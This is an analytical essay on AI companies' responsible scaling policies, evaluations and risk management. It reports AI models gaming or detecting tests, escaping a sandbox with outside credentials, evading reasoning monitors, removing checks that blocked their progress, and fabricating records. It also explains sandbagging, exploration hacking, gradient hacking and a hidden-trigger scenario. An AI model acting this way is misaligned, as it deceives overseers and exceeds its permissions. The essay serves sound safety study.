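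A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gave a partial answer in the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right*. The researcher described "control arguments", in which a developer does not have to prove that a model has good intentions if it can show that the model could not do serious damage even if it tried. With strong enough countermeasures, developers might be able to use roughly human-level systems to speed up software research, including alignment research, by more than 30 times. The safety case would be "barely acceptable", with a 1–5% chance of doom per year, or about 5–23% over five years. The researcher thought such arguments were unlikely to work for very superhuman models.

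Another commenter doubted the thirtyfold speed-up. The commenter argued that AI help would probably speed up narrow patches and the production of experimental data, but that the hard part was knowing which questions to ask. The commenter thought the speed-up would be lowest for research that might apply to much more capable systems. Control would give people more time to respond to a warning, but it's unclear whether the work done in that time would produce the workable plan that Soares found missing.

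### Two things a test can measure

Hubinger was more confident about the warning, as long as the test was of the right type. Capability evaluations show only what a model could do, while what he called a safety evaluation tests when the model would actually try to do it. One of his readers suggested calling the second type a "propensity evaluation", which is clearer because both types can help to show that a model is safe.

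In *RSPs are pauses done right* he wrote that fine-tuning and careful engineering could make capability evaluations reliable and robust. Reliable safety evaluations did not yet exist, he added there, and would probably have to be understanding-based. He had earlier worked out what has to be true of a model before each method can be trusted:

- **Ordinary testing.** The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks and records what it does. This works only if the model isn't gaming the test.
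- **Reinforcement learning on the task.** The evaluator rewards the model whenever it succeeds. A model that deliberately underperforms should lose the habit, unless it avoids ever succeeding, in which case there is nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking.
- **Fine-tuning on worked examples.** The evaluator might split a set of questions about biological weapons at random, train the model on one part and test it on the rest. To hide its ability, the model would have to interfere with the training process itself, known as gradient hacking. Hubinger expected this to be so difficult that developers could probably trust such tests until models were well beyond human level.
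- **Understanding-based evaluation.** The evaluator measures how well people understand the inside of the model. Hubinger could not say what this would have to assume, because nobody knew how to do it. He wrote three question marks where the assumption should have gone.

Hubinger did not think that disguising tests better could make ordinary testing reliable. He used Christiano's example of a very large number, published as a challenge, whose prime factors nobody has found. A cautious model could behave well until it saw those factors, which it could check instantly but no evaluator could produce.

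Fine-tuning solves this for capabilities, because it trains the model to perform as well as it can. But it can't show what a model tends to do, because training a model towards a behaviour changes the tendencies the evaluator wants to observe.

In the discussion under his post, Hubinger called capability evaluation "mostly a solved problem in theory" that only needed good implementation. The commenter he was answering thought this was overstated. An RSP takes effect when a developer detects an ability and realises that it is dangerous, and either step can fail. To rule out misuse, evaluators also have to elicit as much capability from a model as anyone later could with tools that don't exist yet. The commenter thought the assumptions about gaming the evaluations would probably hold at first and then fail unexpectedly.

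Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* focuses on "more boring failures" than gradient hacking. A model may be better at a task when it uses a strategy no human would use, so training it to imitate people understates its ability. It may also need more examples than the evaluator has. A reader of Hubinger's had made a similar point with the video game Qbert. A model trained on expert play might never reach three million points, but one rewarded for points might find a bug in the game and get there easily. Hubinger agreed that these were tests of different abilities.

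Evaluators can allow for some of this by counting a low success rate as a pass. One commenter who had helped with Anthropic's testing method stressed that a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, with about $1,000 of computing per task and fine-tuning on similar tasks. Christiano shared the enthusiasm for concrete thresholds but called the evaluations extremely rough and preliminary.

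### Models that recognise a test

By 2026 models could often detect when someone was testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

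This measured ability, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The scores also depend partly on the model that wrote the transcripts, which accounted for about 11% of the variation in the models' judgments. But models do mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues recounted Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such awareness rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

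A model that detects it is being tested can distort both types of evaluation. It may hide an ability, behave well because it is being watched, or behave badly because nothing real is at stake. An OpenAI study of 3 November 2026 found errors of the last kind. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), researchers compared six models' results on a test of whether models respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real cases, drawn from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

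In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the test cases, against 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. Their success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material. The researchers warned that they had matched test cases to real ones only approximately and had studied just six models. Still, a company relying on this test would have thought its models worse than they were, which is the safer mistake, but the next error could be in the opposite direction.

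Anthropic's latest results are harder to interpret. The company tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment that is supposed to contain the model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The low escape rate may come from better training, from the suspicion, or from both.

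OpenAI has the same problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reported more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and a greater ability in some tests to evade monitors that read the model's reasoning. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A company therefore can't rely indefinitely on one set of tests written into its policy.

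For this reason companies no longer rely on fixed tests alone. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining them with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for bad behaviour. Infobae reported that the audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user. Transluce, an independent research group, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI checking how well its evaluations capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

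### Thresholds without a clear line

Most of this evidence concerns what models tend to do, which Hubinger had said nobody could test reliably. It does not refute his claim about capability evaluations with fine-tuning. The difficulty with those evaluations has instead been deciding which results count as dangerous.

Companies have been more certain of some verdicts than others. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it was the company's first released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model required them, though it had not established that it did. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known biological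 or chemical weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the next threshold, CB-2, at which it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of this kind.

Anthropic had teams of specialists work on demanding biology problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the company's previous model, Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this was below CB-2, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have reached that threshold.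 An accurate measurement can still give no warning if the company hasn't decided beforehand how to interpret it.

The threshold for AI research is numerical, a sustained twofold acceleration in the pace of development attributable to AI, but people still disagree about whether it has been reached. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show such an acceleration. In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. thezvi argued that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not be confident that Mythos 5.2 fell below the threshold. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, which weakens the objection, although thezvi considered the two models reasonably close in ability. The uncertainty in METR's estimate is much larger than the gap between its central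 value of 1.9 and the threshold of 2.

### Looking inside the models

The test that Hubinger left unspecified in 2023 was meant to remove the need to trust a model's behaviour. Anthropic now has tools that do a small part of this. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal workings reviewed transcripts of its behaviour, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model privately treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the investigator could connect this private treatment to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reported that 43% of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

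These tools can find awareness that a model never mentions, which ordinary testing would miss. But as cheema pointed out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the other test results for the effect.

Anthropic's wider case for safety still combines several kinds of indirect evidence. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argued that its models were very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. The limitations it listed included hidden abilities, sudden changes as models scale, and the possibility that test awareness was more common than it believed.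 Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had also led it to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Hubinger had wanted a test that a developer could pass only by understanding its model, but an argument of this kind can succeed without that understanding.

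## Were the published policies adequate as risk management?

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. To decide whether to continue, a company also needs to know how much risk it is willing to impose on everyone else, and neither Anthropic nor ARC Evals gave a figure for that in 2023. Campos thought this omission was the worst fault of the first RSPs. Some defenders agreed that the policies were insufficient but thought they were a reasonable start.

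### Campos's comparison with ISO 31000

When Campos posted his critique as simeon_c, he had spent four to six months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, chiefly nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards at European and international bodies. He described risk management as demonstrating that risks are below an acceptable level, which gets harder the less people understand a system. Engineers can show that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large catastrophe because they know how it works and how it can fail. Nobody could do that for GPT-5, then a future model. In Campos's view, a developer who has to answer "we don't know" has failed at risk management.

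He listed six steps that most dangerous industries follow in some form:

1. Decide how much risk is tolerable, in both likelihood and severity.
2. Search systematically for everything that could go wrong.
3. Estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk.
4. Change the project until every risk is within the limits set at step 1.
5. Monitor the risks while the project runs.
6. Report the plan and its results, especially to the people who bear the risk.

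Campos thought capability evaluations belonged at step 5, where they can show whether a risk the company already knows about is growing. He complained that RSPs used them in place of the estimates at step 3.

He then compared ARC Evals' five headings with ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization.

| ARC Evals' heading | Corresponding step in ISO 31000 | What Campos found missing |
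|---|---|---|
| Limits | Set criteria for how much risk the organisation may take, how it will measure likelihood and consequences, and how it will count several risks together | Any likelihoods, and so any argument that a model which passes the tests is safe |
| Protections and Evaluation | Analyse the sources, likelihood and consequences of each risk, then compare the result with the criteria | A systematic search for risks, including those that arise when several abilities interact |
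| Response | Choose a treatment, which may mean not starting the activity, and record who is accountable for it and when | A level of risk that the safeguards have to achieve |
| Accountability | Monitor, review and report | Less, since the two are similar here. But Anthropic planned to report after deployment, when the public had already borne much of the risk |

ISO 31000 and its AI version, ISO/IEC 23894, set a low bar. Campos wrote that most people working on European standards considered them weak, and that experts from industries such as medical devices considered them extremely weak.

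One objection is that nobody understands AI well enough to put numbers on its risks. Campos replied that nuclear engineers had the same problem in the 1970s, when reactors failed too rarely to calculate a failure rate from past failures. They estimated the probabilities anyway, and he thought that practising this makes an industry more careful. The US regulator now requires reactor designs to have a theoretical frequency of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years, and the best operating plants achieve about once in a million years. The analogy has limits because a reactor does one job in one place, whereas Campos described the setting of a general AI system as "the world".

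### The failures he ranked highest

Campos's first criticism was that Anthropic gave no probabilities. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to be able to survive in the real world, and unlikely to overcome even simple measures meant to stop it from stealing its own weights. Campos asked whether "unlikely" meant 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. He found the first two alarming and doubted that anyone at Anthropic could demonstrate the third. Without a stated probability, outsiders could not tell after such an event whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck.

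Campos had the same difficulty with ARC Evals' example of a bioweapons threshold. A model would cross it by making most people with any life sciences degree about as effective at developing a bioweapon as people with specialised PhDs. He asked why the threshold was set at most of them, and whether it would be acceptable for a tenth of them to gain this ability. These questions can't be answered without a stated limit on the chance of mass death.

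Campos's next criticism was that RSPs have no process for making the list of dangers complete. An RSP names a few dangers and tests for those. Campos noted that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought the accident was possible.

Campos's third criticism was of the competitor clause, which he called the "white knight clause" because it lets a company that believes it is good race ahead to stop the bad ones. He argued that no company thinks of itself as one of the bad ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say that they had to be at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and Mistral would say that they were preventing a concentration of power. ARC Evals suggested that a company using the clause should justify itself to its board, its employees and the state authorities. Campos doubted that this would deter anyone, since a government alert enough to object would not have needed a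 white knight. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version.

### One per cent

Campos asked some forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how well people could measure capabilities at the time. Their answers were several times higher than 1%, up to 5%. He concluded that if a company cannot rule out a 1% chance of extinction, "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name for its approach. An annual probability of 1% is a hundred times the American limit for reactor core damage, an accident that would kill far fewer people.

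The survey was informal, and Campos published neither the number of respondents nor how he chose them. It was poor evidence by his own standards. But his argument requires only that Anthropic could not show the risk to be lower than the estimates, and Anthropic had not tried to.

Some defenders of the policy thought ASL-3 models were far less dangerous than this. One commenter thought they were almost certainly below the level at which an existential catastrophe was possible. Hubinger thought an unreleased model that only just qualified as ASL-3 posed little risk. But he pointed out that Anthropic had defined ASL-3 only by a lower bound, so without a definition of ASL-4, the category would eventually include models that might pose an existential risk. Campos's respondents and Anthropic's defenders may therefore have been thinking of quite different models.

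Campos also objected that Anthropic had specified the safeguards it considered sufficient for ASL-3 before it had finished working out how a model could contribute to a biological attack. He asked whether any result from that work could make the company stop for two years and abandon its ASL-3 plan. He assumed that the planned security would leave a significant chance of Russia or China stealing the weights, and Anthropic had not estimated the possible consequences.

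### His proposed repairs

Campos thought the best course was to start from an existing standard and use the RSPs to fill in its details. He valued ARC Evals' safety margins and its accounts of how particular harms might happen, and the range of protective measures in Anthropic's policy. If companies were going to keep RSPs, he wanted these changes:

- Rename them "voluntary safety commitments", which does not assume that scaling will continue. (Christiano also conceded that "responsible scaling policy" might not be the right name.)
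- Begin each policy with a statement that it is a unilateral promise made during a race, that the company cannot show it is sufficient, and that governments should not adopt it as public policy.
- Point to a second document listing the measures the company does consider sufficient. It could promise to follow them if all other large developers did so too, with reliable enforcement and an exemption from antitrust law.
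- Have a representative panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts estimate the risk of an ASL-3 system. An independent body would choose the panel, and its method would be public.

The panel would estimate the annual chance that each of several states steals an ASL-3 model, and the chance that the stolen model then leaks or contributes to a biological or cyber attack. It would separately estimate the annual chance of a catastrophe through misuse and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the ASL-4 tests trigger. In an invented example, theft has a 10% annual chance and leads to a catastrophe 2% of the time, so it adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual risk of catastrophe. The company could compare that figure with a limit it had set in advance.

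This was the most practical fix because it required no scientific breakthrough and no cooperation from rivals. The estimates might have varied enormously, but under Campos's rule that uncertainty counts against the developer, that variation would itself have been a reason not to proceed.

### Wasil's ideal policy and the real ones

Wasil made a related criticism in the discussion under *RSPs are pauses done right*. He thought a good RSP would list particular tests for particular dangers, such as five tests covering ten dangerous capabilities, and state what would happen at each score. In his hypothetical example, a company would halt scaling if a model scored above 20 on one deception test and resume only when it scored below 10 on another, fairly conservative test. The company would also name the safeguards it would use after a halt was triggered and explain why it expected them to work.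 It would provide evidence that the tests would be ready in time and err on the side of caution, and it would have some way of dealing with rivals who ignored the idea or published a weaker version.

He found that the real policies included promises to improve information security and to have good safety techniques, without much detail about either. The tests were exploratory, with no consensus on how to interpret them. He thought the plan for the most dangerous models amounted to asking the public to trust the company to work something out.

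Wasil accused RSP advocates of a motte-and-bailey, defending a modest claim when challenged but benefiting from a bolder one the rest of the time. An ideal RSP is easy to defend, and he feared that policymakers would assume the defence also applied to the documents companies had actually published. Hubinger answered that he had been describing how things could go well, had mentioned many ways they could fail, and wanted more public scrutiny of the policies.

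Another commenter objected that Anthropic and ARC Evals had left these things out because nobody knew how to write them, and challenged Wasil to propose better commitments. Wasil agreed that the problem was hard, but thought he could improve on Anthropic's policy in a week or two with a few advisers, because he considered it weak. He found only three main commitments in its 22 pages: regular but unspecified tests, good security before building models that could help with bioweapons, and a later definition of ASL-4. He admitted that many of his improvements would be more burdensome for Anthropic, and that the company might refuse them for fear of losing the race. If so, the policy fell short of the ideal partly because of competition, and better science alone would not fix that.

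A third participant thought even Wasil's ideal policy was too weak, because even good tests would cover only problems that somebody had thought of. A developer would also need strong evidence that no catastrophic problems had been overlooked. This participant wanted each company to publish one policy for acting alone and a stricter one for when other companies agreed to it, so that readers could see how much safety was being lost to competition. Hubinger, who noted that he was not a lawyer, believed antitrust law made such agreements impossible unless the White House created an exemption.

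### Were the conditions explicit?

Wasil also complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. Hubinger called this "patently false" and quoted the policy's central promise to pause, its numerical test for autonomy and its standard for expert testing, which Anthropic expected to take at least many dozens of hours per subject.

Habryka thought Wasil was substantially right. The rules for expert testing governed deployment and did not determine when Anthropic would stop building larger models. The rules for scaling were a checklist of security measures, which Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, regardless of how its models turned out. Hubinger replied that Anthropic had to finish the checklist before it had an ASL-3 model, so it would have to pause if the model came first. He agreed that this was a relatively weak commitment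 to pause scaling, and that Anthropic had not yet written any conditions for halting training that were unrelated to security.

Someone else noticed that Anthropic had promised to pause scaling "and/or" delay deployment, and wondered whether it could keep that promise by withholding a model from release while continuing to scale. Hubinger replied that the full document contains two separate sets of commitments, each with its own triggers.

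Hubinger was right that Anthropic's policy stated conditions, but the company already knew how to meet every condition that could stop training at that point. One commenter described the policy as an outline of an RSP and a promise to finish the key parts later, and found this acceptable. They would have liked Anthropic to set out its best current plan for ASL-4, using only existing science, and explain why that plan would not be safe enough.

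### Christiano's assessment

Christiano's review of Anthropic's policy was more favourable, although his list of improvements overlapped with the critics' complaints. Besides the concrete test results for ASL-3, he praised four decisions:

- Anthropic had stated a security goal for ASL-3, together with the measures it expected to take to reach it.
- It had to publish a definition of ASL-4 and get the board's approval before scaling past ASL-3.
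- It had said that ASL-4 would probably require security against determined states, which he expected to be extremely difficult.
- It had also said that ASL-4 would require an affirmative case for safety, which would need new science.

He wanted better evaluations with "a clearer relationship to risk", which was close to Campos's main demand. He also wanted someone to work out how outsiders could audit Anthropic's security, which he believed nobody had yet done. He thought board approval for changes was much better than nothing, but he would have preferred effective independent oversight. If Anthropic could not yet define ASL-4 more clearly, he thought it could at least describe how it would decide whether a proposed set of safeguards was adequate.

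Christiano welcomed criticism of specific failures because it could push companies to improve and help make the case for stronger regulation. But he thought having an RSP was significantly better than not having one, and did not want people to lose sight of that. If critics examine only companies that have published policies, the most open company may attract the most criticism, and others may decide it is safer to publish nothing. Critics can avoid this by grading every large developer on the same questions.

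### Ranking the summit policies

The UK government made such a comparison possible in October 2023 by asking several companies to describe their safety policies under the same nine headings. Soares ranked six of them in his review for MIRI, with help from his colleague Matthew Gray, who had read the answers more closely. They compared their rankings with one by reviewers at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) in Cambridge. In the table, ≫ marks a large gap and ≈ a near tie.

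| Reviewer | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Soares | Anthropic > OpenAI ≫ DeepMind > Microsoft ≫ Amazon ≫ Meta |
| Gray | OpenAI ≈ Anthropic ≫ DeepMind ≫ Microsoft > Amazon ≫ Meta |
| CFI | Anthropic ≫ DeepMind ≈ Microsoft ≈ OpenAI ≫ Amazon ≫ Meta |

Soares preferred Anthropic's policy to OpenAI's mainly because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously. Gray thought it was too early to say which was better, since OpenAI had not yet published its full policy. Soares had ranked Microsoft above DeepMind in an earlier draft, but changed his mind when Gray pointed out that DeepMind mentioned a model helping to make a bioweapon, whereas Microsoft never mentioned biological, nuclear or other catastrophic risks.

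CFI's reviewers had asked only whether the companies gave the government what it requested. Soares said he would give every company an F, though some would get a much higher F than others. Because he objected to any progress towards AI smarter than humans, better wording could not change that grade unless the company also agreed to stop.

Gray found little in such documents to grade. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and he could not say whether the difference mattered. He thought a proper evaluation would have to look at what companies had done and said elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to him to have thought hardest about releasing models safely, while Amazon as a company seemed to have more impressive security than either.

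Soares proposed a panel of independent actuaries who would assess the risk from each major lab separately from its benefits. Governments could use the results to decide whether a lab should be allowed to continue. In principle, they could also use them to set insurance premiums, which the lab would pay immediately to everyone it endangered. Soares noted that a fully correct scheme would also set money aside for possible future people, because otherwise those alive today would have an incentive to accept too little money for putting the future at risk.

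This resembles Campos's panel of forecasters, but Soares wanted it to cover a company's actual behaviour as well as one class of model. Actuaries ordinarily set premiums by studying past losses, but there are no past extinctions to study, so the premiums would depend heavily on who chose the panel. Karnofsky's estimate alone had ranged from 10% to 90%.

### Independent gradings since 2025

Campos had heard people excuse the first policies as early versions that companies would improve over time. He asked for an example of any industry that had done this within about five years, because the only ones he could think of, such as aviation, had taken decades and many crashes. Independent reviewers have since assessed the AI companies' progress.

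In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, giving a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. They calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

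| Area | Best practice of all companies combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

Companies could improve most on governance, where they can copy each other or borrow from older industries. They have much less to copy for risk analysis, the subject of Campos's first complaint.

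The newest grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Each expert graded only some of the areas and chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. xAI received a D, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

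Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework. According to the institute, their grades largely reflected Chinese regulation. xAI had one, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about deployment. Publishing this framework earned xAI only slightly more credit than publishing nothing.

The two gradings are not independent of each other or of the earlier dispute. Campos co-wrote Stelling and colleagues' study, which took its criteria from a risk-management framework he had helped to write. The Future of Life Institute used the same set of indicators and some of the same evidence, although its own panel did the scoring. The institute had also called for a pause in 2023. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quoted the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".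 According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, objected that the index did not suit its approach.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores may also be natural for such a young field. They checked whether the documents contained commitments, not how good those commitments were or whether companies kept them. Their individual findings are therefore more useful than the totals for judging what has happened to the faults of 2023.

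| Fault in the first policies | State of the policies in 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| No stated limit on risk | Not repaired. Stelling and colleagues scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk |
| No systematic search for unknown dangers | Mostly not repaired. Most companies scored near zero, though Google DeepMind had extended its policy to manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models |
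| Competitor clause | Not repaired. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall everywhere at once |
| Blank higher levels | Partly repaired. Anthropic has defined thresholds such as CB-2, but companies still mostly answered the danger of losing control of a model with plans for research |
| Vague consequences | Mostly not repaired. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisers |
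| Little independent oversight | Partly repaired at Anthropic, which had promised outside audits and described a role like that of a chief risk officer. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit |

Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They argued that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Large developers now also have a legal incentive to use vague wording, because California can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, and a vague promise is harder to violate.

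Anthropic has added some numbers since 2023, such as the twofold acceleration in its threshold for AI research. But that number describes what a model can do, and Campos had asked for the probability of harm. Anthropic's latest rating of the risk from misalignment, "low" instead of "very low", is as hard to interpret as the "unlikely" in its first policy.

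## Did endorsing the policies undercut calls for a stop?

A company can keep every promise in its RSP and still do harm if other people draw the wrong conclusions from the policy. Campos worried that the words "responsible scaling" would mislead policymakers into thinking that somebody was handling the risks. Others called RSPs safety-washing, which means making a dangerous activity look responsible through measures that do little to reduce the danger. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who were leaders of Conjecture, accused many safety researchers of dishonestly praising RSPs in public while believing in private that all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) should stop.

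### How praise could weaken the case for a halt

The critics' argument about legitimacy has four steps:

1. Respected safety researchers praise RSPs or help to write them.
2. Officials, who can't judge the technical questions themselves, infer that there is a safe way to go on scaling.
3. People who ask for a stop begin to look extreme, because even the experts who worry most about AI seem content with less.
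4. The companies go on racing and can cite the researchers when anyone objects.

Endorsing the policies could undercut calls for a halt even if everyone was honest and the policies did some good. A policy that removed a fifth of the danger could still leave everyone worse off if it also ruined a good chance of a halt. But this argument holds only if endorsements affect what officials consider safe and some officials would otherwise have taken a halt seriously.

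Leahy and Alfour said they had experienced the last two steps themselves. When they discussed a moratorium with investors, business contacts and politicians, they often heard that they were a minority and that most of the safety community disagreed with them. By that community they meant mainly the people around Open Philanthropy. They wrote that everyone racing to build AGI used this disagreement against them. Another critic objected to the second step, arguing that Anthropic's policy assumed from the start that risk management could make further scaling acceptable, so governments that adopted its framework would create a false perception of safety.

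One reader of Leahy and Alfour argued instead that the safety community, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, had made campaigners' work far easier, because chief executives who say that AI might kill everyone give the idea credibility. Without those three companies, the reader argued, Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would probably lead the field, and their leaders might dismiss the danger as science fiction. Someone else replied that prominent scientists already knew the arguments and would have taken them seriously once they saw capable systems, whoever built them.

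Both effects could be real, since they concern different beliefs. An executive's warning may convince an official that AI is dangerous, and the same executive's policy may then persuade them that the companies have the danger under control. Only the second effect matters to the legitimacy argument.

In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Leahy and Alfour's essay, someone with experience in animal advocacy doubted that other social movements would have made progress without compromise. Another commenter replied that movements also benefit from a radical flank, whose demands make the moderates look reasonable. This probably didn't answer Leahy and Alfour's objection, since they were complaining that their demand already made RSPs look moderate, and they did not want RSPs to succeed.

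### The charge of lying

Leahy and Alfour said they had met too many people who thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this was infeasible, so they should argue for something feasible instead. These people reasoned that others would take them less seriously on the feasible proposal if they also admitted to an extreme view, so they should be tactical about what they said while avoiding outright lies.

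Leahy and Alfour answered in the essay that hiding your beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever your intentions. They also thought the tactic was self-defeating. People who kept quiet because a halt lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public takes seriously, were helping to keep it there, and each person's silence made it harder for the next to speak.

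Leahy and Alfour then made a harsher accusation, of "lying for personal gain", against anyone who said things mainly to mislead others about what they believed, and did so to gain influence. Their earlier standard did not depend on intentions, so a critic had to show only that the audience would predictably end up with a false belief. The harsher accusation requires evidence of motive, and they gave none for anyone they named. A commenter who agreed with most of the essay called this part silly, because anything a person does to bring about a good future for everyone would count as personal gain.

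They thought people were hiding the belief that in a saner world all AGI progress would already have stopped, and that without a stop there was more than a 10% chance that everyone would die. They wrote that the "loudest silence" came from Christiano, and accused others of using his RSPs to safety-wash scaling. They said anyone who held the belief could prove them wrong by writing it down publicly. They hoped ARC and Open Philanthropy would issue a joint press release, and that safety staff at the companies, and then the company leaders who agreed, would echo it.

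They accepted that honesty might reduce a person's influence and might even seem to that person to make catastrophe more likely. They still thought honesty was right, partly because tactical speech has more unintended consequences than people expect and partly because junior people copy their leaders.

### What Amodei and ARC Evals had said about a moratorium

Leahy and Alfour gave two examples of RSP supporters calling a moratorium extreme. In one, they said Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to frame a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. He had called a halt extreme on the 6 October podcast, but Leahy and Alfour left out that he also had some sympathy with the idea.

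Amodei did not repeat the remark to governments, and he did not mention a moratorium in his prepared speech at the Bletchley summit. He said that RSPs were no substitute for regulation, and that Anthropic's was a first attempt and "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways". He hoped governments would take the best parts of each company's policy and turn them into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

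In the speech, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was open about the policy's flaws but said much less about the size of the danger. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that Amodei had implied a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe on a recent podcast, and complained that he had not said so when he testified to the US Senate. He gave the summit no figure either, so officials could have left without learning how likely he thought a catastrophe was. He did warn of systems that might escape human control and "pose a significant threat to society", and added that the growth in computing power was unlikely to slow in the next few years.

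This is a fair complaint about Amodei, but the main accusation does not fit him, because he seems to have opposed a halt in private as well as in public. A commenter on a later interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, reported him as saying that he was not at all an advocate of pausing the technology and that a pause was not even possible. The commenter contrasted this with a March 2023 Anthropic post, which accepted that halting AI progress might become necessary.

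The other example was ARC Evals' description of RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research who was friendly with many of the people being criticized, answered in the discussion under Leahy and Alfour's essay that the phrase did not rule out better options. Joe Collman replied that it still suggested to readers that a pause was not a sensible aim, and that this needed no argument. He added that a practical step isn't pragmatic if it predictably raises the risk, so ARC Evals should have compared the risks first, or at least said that the question was hard.

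Greenblatt then partly changed his position. He agreed that ARC Evals should have said its conclusion was not entirely obvious, but he did not consider the omission a huge error.

### Second-best policies

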